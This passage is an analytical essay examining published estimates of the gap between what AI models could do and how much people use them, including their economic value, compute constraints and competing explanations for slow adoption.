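Of the four published figures that look like direct measures of unused capability, only two compare what AI could do with what people use it for. Anthropic found a gap of 61 percentage points between feasible and covered tasks in computing jobs. EconEvals, a Stanford project, found little Claude use for 79% of the tasks that a chatbot could speed up. MIT's Iceberg Index instead compares AI's potential in two groups of jobs, and an OpenAI report compares heavy users of ChatGPT with typical ones.

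### Feasible tasks and covered tasks

Anthropic measures observed exposure, the share of a job's tasks that are both feasible for AI and seen in work-related Claude usage. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the 2023 exposure ratings with Claude usage from August and November 2025. They reported that AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while observed exposure was 33%.

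Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula for a single task, which in words is:

*task score = enough use (0 or 1) × feasible (0 or 1) × automation weight (0.5 to 1)*

"Enough use" means at least 100 observations in the usage data, or about 0.0025% of traffic. "Feasible" means the task scored at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings, a threshold that includes tasks that need added software. The automation weight is 1 if Claude does the task by itself and 0.5 if it only assists. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

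On this definition, only drafting is feasible for the office worker with the 40-hour week, and it takes up 10 hours, or 25% of the week. The worker uses AI for 4 of those hours, or 10% of the week, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points. The formula can't produce this gap because the score depends on how all Claude users together treat the task.

| What Claude's records show for drafting | Feasible | Observed exposure | Gap |
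|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 observations | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| At least 100, all assistance | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| At least 100, all automation | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

Counting assistance at half weight suits Massenkoff and McCrory's purpose of measuring the risk that AI displaces workers. But it overstates unused capability, because a worker who gets help from Claude is using AI. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task but only for assistance, observed exposure would be 47%, and the other 47 percentage points would be counted as unused.

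Anthropic classifies a query as assistance when the user asks Claude to critique their work, explain something or refine work with them. It classifies a query as automation when Claude does the task with little or no further input. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), about 40% of queries from Claude's Free and Pro users were automation in August 2025, compared with 70% of queries through the API.

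The half weight seems to have a modest effect. Mouchel and colleagues report that 7.6% of tasks have a positive score and that the average score across all tasks is 0.067, so the average weight for covered tasks is about 0.88. If computing tasks have a similar average weight, counting assistance in full would raise coverage from 33% to about 38%.

The usage threshold has the opposite effect, which could be much larger. A task that passes it counts as covered even if most people who do the task have never tried AI. Bick and colleagues' survey found very few activities for which most people regularly use AI. If people used AI for 40% of the time they spend on covered computing tasks, actual use would be about 15% rather than 38%.

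The threshold can also exclude some use. When O\*NET lists two very similar tasks, Massenkoff and McCrory split the conversations between them. If 150 conversations became 75 for each task, neither would meet the threshold.

The comparison leaves out all use of other companies' models. Including it would probably narrow the gap noticeably, since the logs of different chatbots record quite different mixes of tasks.

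The 94% probably gives full weight to tasks that need added software. When those tasks had half weight, Frank and colleagues got an average score of 0.74 for the same group of jobs. An average of 0.94 on that scale would require at least 88% of the work to be directly exposed. If the 94% does give those tasks full weight, some of the 61-point gap is work that people could give to AI only after somebody built or connected a product.

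| Change to the calculation for computing jobs | Feasible | In use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 94% | 33% | 61 points |
| Half weight for tasks that need added software | About 74% | 33% | About 41 points |
| Full weight for assistance | 94% | About 38% | About 56 points |
| Full weight for assistance, but people use AI for only 40% of the time they spend on covered tasks | 94% | About 15% | About 79 points |

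Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that their method involves judgement calls at every step, but they found it reassuring that the ranking of occupations hardly changes when they make those calls differently. The stable ranking supports using the measure to find the most exposed jobs. But the size of the gap depends on the scores themselves, which could change even if the ranking didn't. The gap also varies within the group. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers, so at most 25% of their work can be feasible but uncovered.

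Coverage can't exceed potential, because the formula gives a score of zero to any task that the 2023 ratings call infeasible, however often people use Claude for it. Such tasks made up 3% of Claude usage. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, therefore treats the measure as a hybrid of feasibility and use. The formula also doesn't account for whether Claude did the task well. Anthropic found in a January 2026 report that factoring in Claude's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, changes which jobs appear exposed.

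### Exposed tasks with little Claude use

Wan and colleagues, who built EconEvals, compared potential and use across US occupations. Their simulated interviews, described earlier, identified 7,159 tasks on which a chatbot could save at least 25% of the time. Claude usage was low for 5,681 of them (79.4%), meaning that each made up less than 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Examples include online merchants calculating their revenue and expenses, and architects administering construction contracts, where a chatbot could summarise clauses and write up notes from calls with contractors.

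The comparison has the advantage that both sides concern chatbots, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory count tasks as feasible even if they need software that may not exist. But Wan and colleagues' cutoff is a share of traffic, so a task that few people do will rarely reach it. If Claude.ai handled 100 million work conversations a week, a task would need 2,500 of them to reach the cutoff. An occupation with a million workers would get there if one worker in 400 had a single conversation about the task that week, while workers in an occupation of 1,000 would have to average 2.5 each.

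A task can also fall below the cutoff, which widens the measured gap, even if no one uses AI less. For example, if a task accounts for 0.003% of traffic and programmers' growing use of AI raises total traffic by half, the task's share drops to 0.002%.

Anthropic's public data allow a rough test of a looser cutoff. In those data, 17.2% of O\*NET tasks had at least 15 conversations or 5 accounts. That share of today's 18,796 tasks would be about 3,230, compared with the 2,017 that reached Wan and colleagues' cutoff. Of those 2,017 tasks, 1,478 were exposed. If the same proportion of the extra 1,200 or so tasks were exposed, the share of exposed tasks with little Claude use would fall from 79% to 67%. If all of them were exposed, it would fall to 62%. The two datasets don't match exactly, and the 17.2% comes from an older version of O\*NET, but the test suggests that the strict cutoff explains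 only part of the gap.

The 79.4% is also a share of tasks rather than hours. Tasks with a lot of Claude use are probably more common than the rest, which would make the unused share smaller in hours than in tasks. On the other hand, Wan and colleagues count all the work in the 1,478 exposed tasks above the cutoff as used. The table, which counts any use below the cutoff as zero, shows how much these assumptions matter.

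| Average hours in a used task, compared with an unused one | Unused share if AI helps with all the hours in used tasks | Unused share if AI helps with 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 79% | 92% |
| Twice as many | 66% | 86% |
| Four times as many | 49% | 80% |

The two errors roughly cancel if used tasks take, on average, four times as many hours as unused ones and AI helps with 40% of the hours spent on used tasks. Nobody has measured either number for this set of tasks, so the published 79% could be close to the share of hours by luck, or it could be much too high or too low.

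Some recorded use falls on tasks that are not exposed. The simulation predicted a saving of less than 25% on 539 of the 2,017 tasks above the cutoff. Similarly, one version of Mouchel and colleagues' index rated 304 of 1,288 tasks with observed Claude use as unexposed. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping but consist mainly of other work. For example, a nurse might use Claude to write up a visit without spending much less time on the visit as a whole.

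This is a reason to match potential and use task by task, as Wan and colleagues did. Subtracting total used tasks from total exposed tasks would give a gap of 5,142 tasks, which is 539 too few.

In Mouchel and colleagues' test sample of 3,391 tasks, 1,863 were feasible according to the 2023 ratings. Only 257 of those had positive observed exposure, which leaves 86% of feasible tasks uncovered. That is not far from the 79% in EconEvals, although the two estimates of potential come from very different methods. The agreement is weaker evidence about use than about potential, because both figures rely on Claude's records and miss what people do with other models.

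### A fivefold ratio between two groups of jobs

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) measures potential as the total wage value of the skills that AI can perform, taking into account how important each skill is to the job. The paper lists the skills used in 923 US occupations and catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools, including coding tools and systems that automate office workflows. Language models inferred from each tool's description which skills it could perform, and people reviewed the results.

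The index credits AI with a skill if a suitable tool exists. For example, a commercial tool that reconciles invoices can count for a hospital as well as a bookkeeping firm, even if it has never worked with the hospital's systems. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that assuming skills transfer between jobs in this way gives an upper bound. But they consider the estimate conservative in one respect, because it covers tools already in production rather than everything the best models can do in tests.

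"The Iceberg Index" reports as its main result that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion, across administrative, financial and professional work. It contrasts this with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, or about $211 billion, which it describes as visible AI adoption. The iceberg illustration could easily lead a reader to conclude that AI could do five times as much work as it does now.

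But the 2.2% does not measure use. Chopra and colleagues calculated it with the same method as the 11.7%, applied to 1.9 million workers in technology jobs. If every programmer stopped using AI and every accountant started, the Surface Index would still be 2.2% and the gap between the two figures would be the same.

The ratio depends on a state's mix of jobs. Tennessee has a Surface Index of 1.3% and an Iceberg Index of 11.6%, a ratio of almost nine. Washington state has a much higher Surface Index, at 4.2%, because technology jobs make up more of its workforce. Tennessee's higher ratio would be the same even if its office workers used AI more than those in any other state.

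Chopra and colleagues compared the Surface Index with Claude usage by sorting states into three groups on each measure. They found that 69% of states fell into the same group on both, compared with about 37% expected from random sorting into groups of the same sizes, so the two measures are related. People use Claude more in states with more technology work, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that work they use it for.

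According to the FAQ for Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index*, a score of 12% means that AI overlaps with skills worth 12% of an occupation's wages, not that AI could take 12% of the jobs. The FAQ also says that the index does not model employers' decisions to adopt AI. The index's 11.7% figure can therefore serve as an estimate of potential, but calculating the gap also requires a matching estimate of the wage value of work that people already do with AI.

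### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's comparison has the opposite problem, because it measures use but not potential. *Ending the Capability Overhang* counts the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out an answer, used by subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message.

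Token counts measure how much computation an answer took, not how useful it was. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten times to solve a puzzle and never gets a correct answer may use more tokens than a manager who gets a good summary of a contract on the first attempt. Better results can also take fewer tokens, as they did when OpenAI changed two settings for the ARC-AGI-3 games. If a new model improved office work in a similar way, people would get more from AI but appear, by token count, to use it less.

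The ratio would be a poor measure of unused capability even if OpenAI had counted something more useful, such as finished tasks. Suppose the median user finishes 10 tasks a week with AI and the heavy user finishes 70. If everybody doubles their use, the figures become 20 and 140, so unused capability falls but the ratio is still seven. If instead a new model doubles the number of tasks AI could do and nobody changes their habits, unused capability grows and the ratio is still seven.

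Any product that some people use much more than others will produce a ratio like this. Usage often roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people are light users and a few are very heavy ones. For that distribution:

*95th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.645 × σ)*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of usage. A ratio of seven corresponds to a σ of about 1.18, whether the median user sends one message a day or a hundred. A gym could calculate the same ratio for its members, but could not use it to determine how much the typical member should exercise.

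OpenAI recognises part of this problem in a footnote, calling the comparison an "imperfect proxy" because it does not measure the most that AI tools can do. OpenAI nevertheless argues that the figure understates the gap, since it leaves out the more expensive Pro plan and features available only through the API. It adds that its own employees use 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median Plus user. But people who build AI probably have more work that suits it than most subscribers do, so their use is not a realistic target for everyone else.

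The report's figures on features that people have never tried come closer to measuring unused capability. Among paying ChatGPT Enterprise users who were active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Even these are upper limits on the share of users who are missing out. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that some of the 19% may have no data to analyse.

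OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This doesn't show that a typical user would save as much by using the same features. Because of the job, a financial analyst may use data analysis more than a receptionist does and save more time with it.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing light use as a problem. The report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments partnerships in areas such as education, health and cybersecurity. As Heise notes, greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI. This is a reason to be sceptical of the claim that the token counts show how much more AI people should be using, though not to doubt the counts themselves.

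### The four figures side by side

In the Anthropic figures, 65% of feasible work in computing jobs is uncovered (61 of 94 points), compared with 79% of exposed tasks across all occupations in EconEvals. A smaller gap in computing is to be expected, given how much people use Claude for coding. Both figures support the conclusion that people used Claude little or not at all for most of the tasks it could have sped up, but neither gives the number of unused hours.

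| Source | Unit | Potential | Use | Gap | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Tasks in computing jobs, weighted by time | 94% | 33% | 61 points | Too wide because other companies' models are missing; too narrow because light use can count as full coverage |
| Wan and colleagues | Number of exposed tasks | 7,159 | 1,478 | 5,681 (79.4%) | Too wide because tasks that few people do rarely reach the cutoff; too narrow because all work in used tasks counts as used |
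| Chopra and colleagues | Wage value of skills | 11.7% | Not measured (2.2% is potential in technology jobs) | Unknown | Potential too high where a tool exists but would not work in a particular job |
| OpenAI | Reasoning tokens per Plus user | Not measured | Heavy users consume seven times as much as the median user | Unknown | Counts computation instead of results and treats heavy use as the standard |

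## What would the unused capability be worth?

Researchers have estimated both what AI would add to the economy if people used it much more widely and what the hours it already saves are worth. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the difference, and the two kinds of estimate use methods too different to subtract one from the other.

Estimates of wider use mostly rely on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains roughly in proportion to how much it spends on that task:

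*gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × task's cost saving)*

The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it. For work that people do, a task's share of GDP is its share of all wages multiplied by labour's share of national income.

In a hypothetical economy, everyone has the office worker's 40-hour week and wages make up 60% of GDP. Drafting takes a quarter of the week, so it accounts for a quarter of wages and 15% of GDP.

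| Work | Share of GDP | Cost saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Analysis | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| In person | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 60% | | 11.25% |

These workers already save 2 of their 40 hours with AI, which is worth 3% of GDP, so the unused part is worth about 8.25% of GDP. Output would rise by that much only if employers found equally valuable work for the freed hours.

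The theorem is an approximation for small changes in a competitive economy without distortions. When savings are large, the gain also depends on how people respond when a task gets faster. A worker who spends 10 hours drafting and becomes twice as fast might write the same number of documents and spend the 5 hours saved on the rest of the job. The worker could also keep drafting for 10 hours and write twice as many documents, which helps only if somebody needs the extra ones.

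### About 1% over ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to the United States in a paper that first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied a few averages instead of adding up thousands of tasks:

*20% exposed × 23% profitable × 27% labour saving × 57% labour share ≈ 0.7%*

This is the rise in TFP over a whole decade. GDP would grow by slightly more, about 1%, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

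The exposed share comes from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The profitable share comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. The labour saving is the average from two trials. In one, AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40%, and in the other it made customer-service agents 14% more productive.

The result is very sensitive to the two middle numbers:

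| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI saves 80% of the labour instead of 27% | 2.1% |
| All exposed work is profitable to automate | 3.1% |
| Both | 9.1% |

The 1% figure is a poor upper limit on what current models could add. The trials used much weaker models, and the share of work that is profitable to automate was estimated for a different technology. The figure also excludes work that would cost more to automate than it would save, so it doesn't measure how much work AI could do.

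*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important channels. This objection matters more for a forecast of AI's total impact than for an estimate of the value of time savings on existing work. But current models can also help with research, and adding up time savings on existing tasks leaves out the value of any discoveries that result.

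Other forecasters have used newer numbers in the same framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Like the other cutoffs, this one leaves out automatable work in jobs below it.

### 1.8% a year

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) gives a much larger estimate. It uses a sample of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long the work would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%.

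They then matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and weighted each task by its estimated share of working time and its occupation's share of US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. If everyone adopted the same models for the observed tasks over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 gives about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity. Over the decade, that is roughly 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

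Most of this difference comes from how much AI saves on each task, not from how many tasks it helps with. Tamkin and McCrory measure savings on a logarithmic scale:

*task's gain = ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)*

An 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, so it counts as ln(5), or 1.61. If every observed task had that saving, those tasks would need to make up about 11% of wages to produce a total gain of 18% over ten years. Acemoglu's exposed and profitable work makes up 4.6%. So the coverage is less than two and a half times Acemoglu's, while the gain per task is six times his (1.61 compared with 0.27).

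Using the logarithm also means assuming that people do a lot more of whatever AI makes cheaper. If the mix of work stayed the same, cutting the time spent on 11% of it by 80% would free only 9% of working time. Productivity would rise by about 10% over the decade, or 0.9% a year, half the published figure.

Everything else depends on whether Claude can judge how long work takes. Tamkin and McCrory tested this on 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had recorded their hours. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' advance estimates. Claude did well given that it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

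But a correlation shows only that Claude can roughly tell longer tasks from shorter ones. The correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice as high. Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks, which would exaggerate the time AI saves. The test also covered only software tasks, and only the time people take without AI. No comparable test checked Claude's estimates of how long users spent with its help.

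Those estimates leave out anything the user did after the conversation ended, such as checking figures or rewriting a weak paragraph. Suppose checking takes 27% of the unaided time, as it did for experts assessing GDPval work. A 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes with Claude would then need another 24 minutes, and the saving would fall from 80% to 53%. On the logarithmic scale, that would cut the economic gain by slightly more than half, from 1.8% a year to about 0.9%. Tamkin and McCrory note that earlier randomised trials mostly found smaller savings than theirs, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found negative results.

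### Anthropic's correction

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a larger sample and adjusted for two of these problems. It first multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, then accounted for tasks that depend on one another. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this dependence. When σ is 1, the calculation gives the original result. When it is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain for the whole job. When it is above 1, workers can shift towards the tasks where AI helps most.

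| Assumption | Extra productivity growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Discount for failures | 1.2 for Claude.ai, 1.0 for API traffic |
| Tasks depend on one another (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 for Claude.ai, 0.6 for API traffic |
| Workers can shift between tasks (σ = 1.5), no discount for failures | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Nobody knows the right value of σ for most jobs, and it probably varies between them. A freelance translator who works faster can take on more translations, while a nurse who writes notes faster still has the same number of patients to see.

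The discount for failures is probably too small, because it treats failed attempts as saving nothing, when they can waste time. Claude also judged its own success. However, success rates can improve without a better model. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after accounting for task, model and country. Practice may explain this, but early users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people with poor results may have left.

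If US labour productivity grew an extra 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year, it would be about 6% to 13% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. In an economy of around $30 trillion, that would add roughly $2 trillion to $4 trillion to annual output by then, if total working hours didn't change.

This range only approximates the value of unused capability. It includes the gains from people who already use AI, which makes it too high. But it also leaves out tasks that rarely or never appear in Claude's records, including most of the tasks that Wan and colleagues found a chatbot could speed up. The calculation therefore covers the spread of existing uses to more people, but not uses that have hardly begun. It is also based on models from 2025, and newer models can do more.

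### What current use is worth

An International Monetary Fund working paper from July 2026 values the time that AI saves now. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate it at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. For each task, they calculate:

*value = number of AI conversations × hours saved in each × hourly wage*

Changing existing software, for example, accounted for 4.276% of classified Claude conversations in one week of February 2026. Fan and Nguyen assume that people have 800 million AI conversations a week on all platforms, so about 34 million would be about this task. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and the US programming wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved would be worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. The main estimate uses each country's wages instead.

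Nobody outside the AI companies knows the number of conversations, so Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly visitors to Claude.ai. They assume that half of them use it on any given day and have three conversations each, which makes about 200 million conversations a week. They then divide by 25%, their estimate of Claude's share of professional AI use.

Varying these assumptions gives a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Even that range may be too narrow, because the number of conversations comes from a consumer website while the 25% share is based on business customers. Claude's share of consumer traffic is 3% to 4%. Dividing by that share instead would value the time saved at $17 trillion or more, over a fifth of GDP. That is not credible, given how little of their working time most people spend using AI.

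The estimate also counts many conversations that have nothing to do with paid work. In Fan and Nguyen's data, 93% of conversations are matched to an occupational task, but Anthropic classified 42% of Claude.ai conversations from the same week as personal and 12% as coursework. When a student gets help with an assignment, the method can count that help as saving an education professional about 2.5 hours. If only the remaining 46% of conversations saved paid time, and they were worth as much as the others on average, the estimate would fall from $2.7 trillion to about $1.2 trillion.

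Fan and Nguyen also tested how much the total depends on the hours saved. Using the low and high ends of Anthropic's confidence intervals gave a range of $2.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. The intervals are narrow for common tasks because they average many conversations, but they would be just as narrow if Claude overestimated the savings in every conversation.

The total also leaves out business traffic through the API. Fan and Nguyen roughly value the traffic through Anthropic's API alone at $1.14 trillion a year, based on the company's revenue and an assumed price per conversation. Some errors therefore make the $2.7 trillion total too high and others make it too low, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

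### Why the two estimates can't be subtracted

The value of unused capability can't be found by subtracting the value of current use from Acemoglu's estimate of potential. The result would be negative, since about 1% of GDP minus 3.4% is −2.4%. People cannot be using more than all of AI's potential, so the two figures must measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
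| Acemoglu | Profitable uses over ten years | United States | About 1% of GDP in total |
| Tamkin and McCrory | Universal use for tasks seen in Claude's records | United States | 1.8% a year in labour productivity for ten years |
| Fan and Nguyen | Time saved by current AI conversations | 86 countries | $2.7 trillion a year in wages |

Fan and Nguyen describe their figure as a snapshot of current use, not an estimate of potential. It values the hours AI saves, whereas the other two estimate the effect on output. If an employee finishes an hour early and spends the time waiting for a colleague, this method counts an hour's wages as saved, even though the firm has produced nothing extra.

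The method can even give a total higher than the number of hours AI could save. In Fan and Nguyen's data, writing a press release with AI saves 1.3 hours per conversation. If the office worker starts six conversations to get one press release right, the total comes to 7.8 hours, more than the 7.5 hours that AI could save in the whole week. Some people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Most estimates of potential start from the hours spent on existing tasks, and this extra work doesn't reduce those hours, though it may be useful.

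Subtracting the value of current AI use from its potential value is valid only if both estimates cover the same workers, tasks and models, and use the same method to value an hour. The example of the office worker with $220 a week in unused value meets these conditions only because its numbers are invented.

### When the work isn't worth automating

Even a correct figure for the time AI could save would overstate what firms could gain, because getting AI to do the work costs money. Svanberg and colleagues' computer-vision study, the best-known attempt to measure this, found that most of the exposed work would cost more to automate than firms would save, largely because of the upfront cost of building and installing a system. Acemoglu's 23% is the share of exposed work that firms would save money by automating.

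That share is now mainly of historical interest. A firm in the study needed a vision system adapted to each job, whereas a chatbot can draft letters, summarise contracts and write code without adaptation. But the same reasoning applies to work that needs access to a firm's own data. In the example of the 40-hour week, the link to company data would save each worker 2.5 hours of analysis a week, worth $5,200 a year. If the link cost $26,000 a year to build and maintain, a firm would need five such workers to break even. A company with 50 would save ten times the cost, but one with three would save less than the cost and would be right to leave the capability unused.

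Estimates of potential therefore shouldn't count every unused hour as a missed opportunity or assume that today's costs are permanent. If a software company sold the same link to many firms for $5,000 a year, even a firm with a single analyst would gain slightly more than it paid.

### Jobs in which everything has to go well

Hulten's theorem adds up the gains from separate tasks. But in many jobs, one bad step can spoil the rest, as when a missed deadline spoils an excellent legal brief. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which output depends on the product of all the tasks' qualities. Economists call this an O-ring technology, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

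Suppose a job has five tasks and a worker does each at 90% quality. The overall quality is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An AI could take over one task, but only at 70% quality. The worker would then have more time for the other four and could raise them to 95%. The overall quality would be 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or 57%, so the firm is better off without the AI. If the AI's quality on its one task rises to 75%, the overall quality becomes 61% and the firm should adopt it.

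Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may do best by adopting AI for several tasks at once or for none. A small improvement in one task can therefore change the decision about the whole job. They conclude that adding up exposure task by task overstates how much work AI will displace. Workers may earn more under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

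The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a chain. If AI can do only steps 1, 3 and 5 of a process, a person has to do steps 2 and 4 and hand the work back each time. If AI can also do steps 2 and 4, it can run all five without interruption, and automating those two might save more time than automating the first three did. Demirer and colleagues therefore find that productivity does not rise in proportion to AI quality.

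These models show how adding up separate savings could mislead, but they don't provide a correction for the whole economy. The sum is too high where AI helps with scattered steps and a person still has to check each one. It can be too low where a firm reorganises a process so that AI handles many steps in a row. Tamkin and McCrory make a similar point about electricity and computing, whose largest benefits came after firms had reorganised production around them.

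### Could existing chips do the work?

Using more of AI's potential would also take more computing power. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run enough AI at once to do the work of about 7 million full-time human workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate counts only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

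They divided the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the tokens needed for a day's work:

*digital workers = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per human workday*

One estimate of OpenAI's token output, based on its chips and on ChatGPT's message volume, is about 19 trillion a day. It is much harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would imply 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same chips could support only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

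OpenAI has added many chips since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half its computing power that year to serve users. This serving capacity is about 1.8 times what Denain and colleagues assumed, which would raise their central estimate to around 13 million digital workers.

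*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. It assumes that a day of one researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

If 100 million workers each had the same 5.5 unused hours a week as the office worker, the total would be 550 million hours a week, or about 14 million full-time jobs. On the central estimate, OpenAI's chips could have supplied almost that much, but only if the company had turned away existing users, because the estimate covers all of its serving capacity, including what was already in use.

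Other companies have most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the supply goes to smaller AI companies, open-weight models and other uses such as recommender systems. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second in late 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6. This would support between 16 million and 640 million digital workers, at the roughly 2.7 million tokens per workday implied by the estimate of 7 million workers. The low end would barely cover the 14 million jobs in the example, even if the chips did nothing else, and the high end is more than 40 times that number of jobs.

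A shortage would first lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits. Denain and colleagues estimated that an hour of software work cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. At those prices, most successful uses would still be worth the money if the cost tripled, though some routine office work would not.

Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run models is more than tripling each year. If each task kept using the same amount of computation, a shortage in this example would delay the use of existing capability by at most a year or two. But long-running agents can use far more computation than a chatbot, as the bills of OpenAI's researchers show. If an office worker's agent needed ten times as many tokens for the same hour of analysis, it would use ten times as much of the supply. At the top of that price range, the hour would then cost $100 instead of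 the $40 the employer pays now.

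## Is the gap slow adoption, or are the models missing something?

An insurer that doesn't use AI to sort its claims may be missing an easy saving, or it may have tried and found that the model makes too many mistakes. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by subtracting use from potential. The gap has three main explanations. If users and firms are slow to adopt AI, it could do much more for the economy without better models. If the models lack abilities that real jobs need, they would have to improve first. If other steps limit how much work gets finished, speeding up tasks with AI won't add much unless firms change those steps too.

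### The case for each explanation

AI companies tend to favour slow adoption as the explanation. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo, argues that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar argument, and summed up both companies' position as "users are the bottleneck". But most of Simo's plan is to change the product. OpenAI would connect ChatGPT to other services, let it remember a user's goals, and make its models better at coding, documents and "organizational memory". Closing some of what Simo calls an overhang would therefore require better models, so that part is not a deployment overhang.

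Kevin Scott also speaks of a "capability overhang". In the talk that Microsoft wrote up, he said that today's models can do more than people use them for. Several of his reasons fit the third explanation better. One is that faster coding exposes integration and governance that were already slow. Another is that he can build a prototype from scratch without constraints, but most of the products firms want have many constraints.

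In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the models lack abilities that human workers have. People become valuable at work because they build up context, notice their own mistakes and improve over months, whereas a language model starts each session roughly where it started the last one. Users can leave it written notes, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then writing instructions for the next. Later that year, he added that firms would quickly adopt models that had a worker's abilities, because an AI worker could read all of a firm's documents in minutes, and hiring a person is slow and risky by comparison.

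The best reply to Patel is that AI doesn't have to replace an employee to be useful. A chatbot that retains nothing from one day to the next can still halve the time an office worker spends drafting, and that saving counts towards AI's potential. Firms can also supply some of the missing knowledge through written procedures, as the SkillsBench tests showed. Patel could answer that a new employee learns a firm's approval rules without anyone writing them down, and that nobody thinks to write down everything a job requires.

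The third explanation holds even if the model does its own task perfectly. If a task takes up a share *p* of the time a process needs, and AI makes that task *s* times as fast, then:

*speed-up of the whole process = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)*

If drafting takes 30% of the time needed to agree a contract and AI makes drafting five times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.32 times as fast. Even if drafting took no time at all, the process would be only 1.43 times as fast. Supporters of the other explanations can reply that the remaining 70% isn't fixed, because a firm could drop an approval step or a better model could take one over.

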